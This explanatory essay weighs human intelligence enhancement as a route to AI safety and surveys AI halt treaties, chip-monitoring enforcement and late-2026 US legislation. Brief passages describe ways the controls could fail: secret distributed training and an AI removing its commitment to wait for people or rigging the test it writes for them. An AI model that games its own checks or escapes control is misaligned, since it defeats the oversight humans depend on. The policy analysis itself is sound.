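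Genetic enhancement might also fail to supply the qualities its advocates want. Companies score embryos for IQ because psychologists can measure it cheaply in hundreds of thousands of people. Nobody has a comparable test of how well people notice their own rationalisations. *FAQ*, a post on an effective-altruism forum that defends genetic methods, suggests that if many parents used them, some of their children would have both exceptional intelligence and good judgement. That is plausible, but it requires a large population of enhanced people rather than a small team chosen for its altruism.

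### Would smarter people make AI safer?

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, he concluded that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to solve alignment. He now works on human intelligence amplification (HIA). In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that HIA would reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

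He begins with a "reversal test", a method Bostrom helped devise. Hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the risk. It would be a strange coincidence if people were now at exactly the safest level of intelligence, so making them more intelligent would probably help.

His more detailed arguments concern what extra intelligence would change:

- **Safety needs more ideas than danger does.** It is easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to build a working power station. Similarly, a safe superintelligence takes more understanding than a dangerous one, so extra brainpower should help safety more.
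- **People would have less reason to gamble on AI.** If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, companies could not so easily justify the risk by promising cures.
- **Society would make wiser decisions.** A richer and more capable society could put more effort into monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties.
- **AI researchers would find warnings harder to dismiss.** They can now tell themselves that their critics don't understand the technology. They could not say this so easily to a large number of people who were plainly cleverer and better informed.

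The first argument is the strongest, at least if alignment depends mainly on insight. The second is weak because a shortage of clever people is only one reason companies build AI. They also want workers they can copy, own and run continuously.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects the opposing arguments, though he doesn't endorse all of them. The most important is that AI research may benefit more from extra brainpower than alignment research does. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can run many experiments, see at once which ones worked, and combine their results with other people's. Alignment researchers often can't test their ideas on the systems that matter because those systems don't exist yet. They also have to understand many earlier failures before they can contribute much. Extra researchers could therefore speed up both fields and still leave alignment further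 behind.

Regulation might also fall behind. Officials need time to understand the danger and negotiate rules, and most people alive today would never receive the enhancement. That risk weakens the reversal test, since institutions have adapted to people of roughly present intelligence and might fail to control much cleverer ones. Benson-Tilsen also considers whether enhancement might increase ability but not wisdom, which he compares to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

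A commenter on the essay estimates that about 7.5 million people have an IQ above 145, revised down from 11 million, and says almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. This is rough evidence against the hope that sufficiently clever people will see the danger for themselves. AI companies also already employ some of the cleverest people in the world. The evidence doesn't show that intelligence is useless, since many of these people may have considered the risk and judged it small.

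Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a carefully chosen team, which would avoid some of these problems. Benson-Tilsen, however, assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because he considers restricting it impractical and morally fraught. Nobody could then stop enhanced people from joining AI companies, so the effect on safety would depend largely on whether a halt was already in force, and without one enhancement could easily make matters worse.

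### How long would the halt have to last?

The programme would have to develop a method, wait for any children to grow up, and give the enhanced people time to solve alignment. If the last stage takes ten years, which is only a guess, the total times are roughly as follows.

| Route | Developing the method | Growing up | Total with ten years of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of embryo selection | None | 25 years | 35 years |
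| Repeated selection or many edits | 5 to 10 years | 25 years | 40 to 45 years |
| Enhancing adult brains, including with implants | 20 to 30 years | None | 30 to 40 years |
| Uploading | At least 19 years | None | At least 29 years |

The first route is available now, but a gain of 5 to 7 IQ points would not produce a von Neumann. The estimate of 5 to 10 years for stronger genetic methods comes from the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, and assumes spending of perhaps $200 million to $1 billion. A more sceptical commenter thinks doctors would want to see one lightly altered generation reach adulthood before trying anything stronger, and guesses about 50 years, which would bring the total to 60. Prodigies who started research at 18 would save seven years.

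The figures for adults are even less certain. *FAQ* estimates that adult methods will take decades, because each experiment on a living brain could last months or years and nobody knows which changes would work. Twenty to thirty years is one interpretation of that estimate. The figure for uploading is the optimistic estimate for mapping a human brain's wiring. A working emulation would take longer, and *FAQ* expects uploading to be slower than genetic methods. But an upload that ran ten times as fast as a person could do ten years of research in one.

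The halt could be shorter than the programme. If dangerous AI were ten years away, a 40-year programme that started now would need a 30-year halt. Each year that scientists cut from the programme would also shorten the halt by a year, which is a good reason to start early.

*FAQ* uses a calculation to argue that faster enhancement is valuable even without a halt. Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that someone builds an AI that kills everyone. The chance of surviving 40 years is then 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent, and the chance of surviving 50 years is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If enhancement made the world safe after 40 years instead of 50, it would reduce the risk by about one percentage point.

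One percentage point matters a great deal when everyone's life is at stake, but on the same assumptions enhancement would come too late in more than 98 cases out of 100. With an annual risk of 5 per cent, it would still come too late in about 87. A halt matters far more than achieving enhancement a decade sooner, unless dangerous AI is much further off than assumed here.

### Can governments enforce a halt?

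Vinge thought that if a singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. A ban might also drive research into secret laboratories.

Vinge is probably right about a ban in one country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, they might gain a couple of years. Both periods are far too short to raise a generation of scientists.

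His argument is weaker against an agreement that binds all the serious competitors, because a machine that nobody can control gives no advantage to the country that builds it. But the steps leading up to such a machine are valuable, and nobody knows which will be the last safe one, so governments would have to give up real benefits before the danger was obvious.

Some competitors seem to want a common limit. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called for slower progress in September, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. We would expect this if competition was pushing each company to go faster than its leader thought wise. But it is easy to call for slower progress, and none of them has stopped.

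Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted a treaty to show how a halt could work. The United States and China would lead it and other countries would join later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- **Training.** Countries would prohibit any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the limit is well below what companies already do.
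- **Chips.** Owners of more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored facility. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.
- **Research.** Countries would restrict work on more efficient algorithms and chips, and protect whistleblowers who reported violations.
- **Enforcement.** Members could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build a superintelligence and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force against its facilities.

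The treaty would still allow narrow uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, so researchers could use some AI to develop human enhancements.

Monitoring chips would make secret research difficult in the short term. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A secret laboratory running 16 of them at half capacity would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such laboratories working together could do it in about two weeks, which helps explain why the draft also restricts research on spreading training across many sites. Few companies make advanced chips, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that produce them, so inspectors would have a manageable number of places to watch.

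This safeguard gets weaker as the halt gets longer. Suppose the restrictions on research worked fairly well, but algorithms still became twice as efficient every two years. After 40 years, they would be about a million times as efficient. To stay as strict as it was at the start, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 10²⁴ operations to 10¹⁸, which a good home computer could perform in a few hours. Inspectors would then have to police ideas instead of warehouses full of chips. Scher and colleagues accept that better algorithms could undermine the treaty.

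This is a particular problem for a plan that needs a long halt to produce brilliant people. Benson-Tilsen points out that theoretical AI research requires little equipment, is hard to regulate and would benefit greatly from extra intelligence. Some of the enhanced people might discover the algorithms that make the treaty impossible to enforce, possibly around the time others are close to solving alignment.

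Politics could end the halt sooner. Forty years is ten US presidential terms, and the draft allows any country to leave on a year's notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970, so long agreements are possible, but North Korea left it and built a bomb. The two leading members would govern by unanimous consent, so either could block an inspection of its own facilities if that rule covered inspections, though the draft also has each use its intelligence agencies to check on the other. The threat of military force would be much less credible against a nuclear power than against a small country.

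Some critics also worry that machines might improve very suddenly once a halt ended. A commenter in *New report*, a LessWrong discussion of the draft, replies that governments able to choose a gradual course now could also choose one later. This is reasonable if they end the halt deliberately, but they may not have that choice if it collapses because someone has cheated.

### Tying AI's progress to people's

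Instead of stopping AI, governments or developers could try to slow it to the pace of human enhancement. Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), proposes an AI that must bring people with it every time it improves itself:

1. The AI chooses the level of intelligence it wants to reach next.
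2. It devises a test to compare its own intelligence with people's.
3. It finds a way to raise people to roughly the new level by changing their nervous systems.
4. Once people have caught up, it completes its own improvement and begins again.

Cortese thinks the danger comes from any mind that greatly exceeds the others around it. If everyone improved together, people would be superintelligent compared with their ancestors but not with one another. He also thinks it would be wrong to let a single machine decide humanity's fate, and equally wrong to lock an intelligent machine into values people chose for it.

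He relies on the AI to enforce the arrangement by treating human enhancement as a necessary part of improving itself. He argues that one advantage is that nobody would have to design a goal that survives repeated self-improvement. But the commitment to wait for people is itself a goal that would have to survive. An AI that could rewrite its own software might remove it as an unnecessary delay. The AI would also write the test, so it could make it easy enough for unenhanced people to pass.

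An outside body could enforce the rule more reliably. For example, the inspectors in MIRI's draft treaty could raise the limit on AI training only after people had reached a certain standard on a test written by people. Governments might find this easier to accept than a complete halt, because AI would still progress, but the inspectors would need all the same monitoring of chips and research.

Making AI wait for human enhancement would slow its development enormously. Cortese acknowledges that an AI can change itself by rewriting a file, whereas a person who changed too much of their brain too quickly might no longer be the same person. OpenAI recently released two flagship models about two months apart. If each new version had to wait 25 years for a genetically enhanced generation, a developer who ignored the rule could release 150 versions at that pace in the meantime. Even if adults could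 receive a useful upgrade every five years, the number would be 30. Companies would have a strong incentive to cheat, and one undetected violation would defeat the rule's purpose.

It is also unclear who has to keep up with the AI. If everyone does, a single person who refuses enhancement can stop all progress, unless others force them to accept it. If volunteers are enough, they and the AI will leave everyone else behind, and the inequality that Cortese wants to prevent will return between enhanced and unenhanced people.

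### What the law allows in December 2026

No US federal law limits how capable an AI system may become. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary vetting of advanced models (Buchanan, *AI Legislative Status*). In September, he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

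The proposal closest to a halt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* adds that the bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in what was then a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, but Trump could still veto the bill.

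The sponsors define superintelligence as an AI, so their ban wouldn't cover enhanced people, though it might cover uploads, which are software. The ban also doesn't quite fit Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, in which enhanced researchers eventually build an aligned superintelligence. Congress would have to repeal the ban before the researchers could build it.

Other proposals would do much less to slow AI down. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the largest models to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The act would also let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. A draft bill from Anthropic is narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government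 could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Under either bill, companies could keep making models more capable as long as no particular model seemed about to cause a disaster.

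By early December, Congress was considering stronger measures. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act and two newer proposals. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which comes closer to what a halt would require, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three has become law.

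The law is much stricter about enhancing people. Since 2015, Congress has used the Food and Drug Administration's budget to stop it from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Britain prohibits clinics from transferring edited embryos to the womb, and China made this a crime after He Jiankui's experiment. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. Embryo selection is less restricted. American parents may choose an embryo for its predicted IQ, though British clinics may test embryos only for serious medical conditions.

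Present law favours AI coming before human enhancement, the reverse of the order Yudkowsky and Soares want. An American company may train a more capable AI next month, but it cannot apply to hold a trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The rules on editing exist for good reasons, since a mistake could harm a child who never consented to the risk and then pass to that child's own children. Relaxing them without tightening those on AI would achieve little, because AI companies would still have decades to work before the first edited children were old enough to help.
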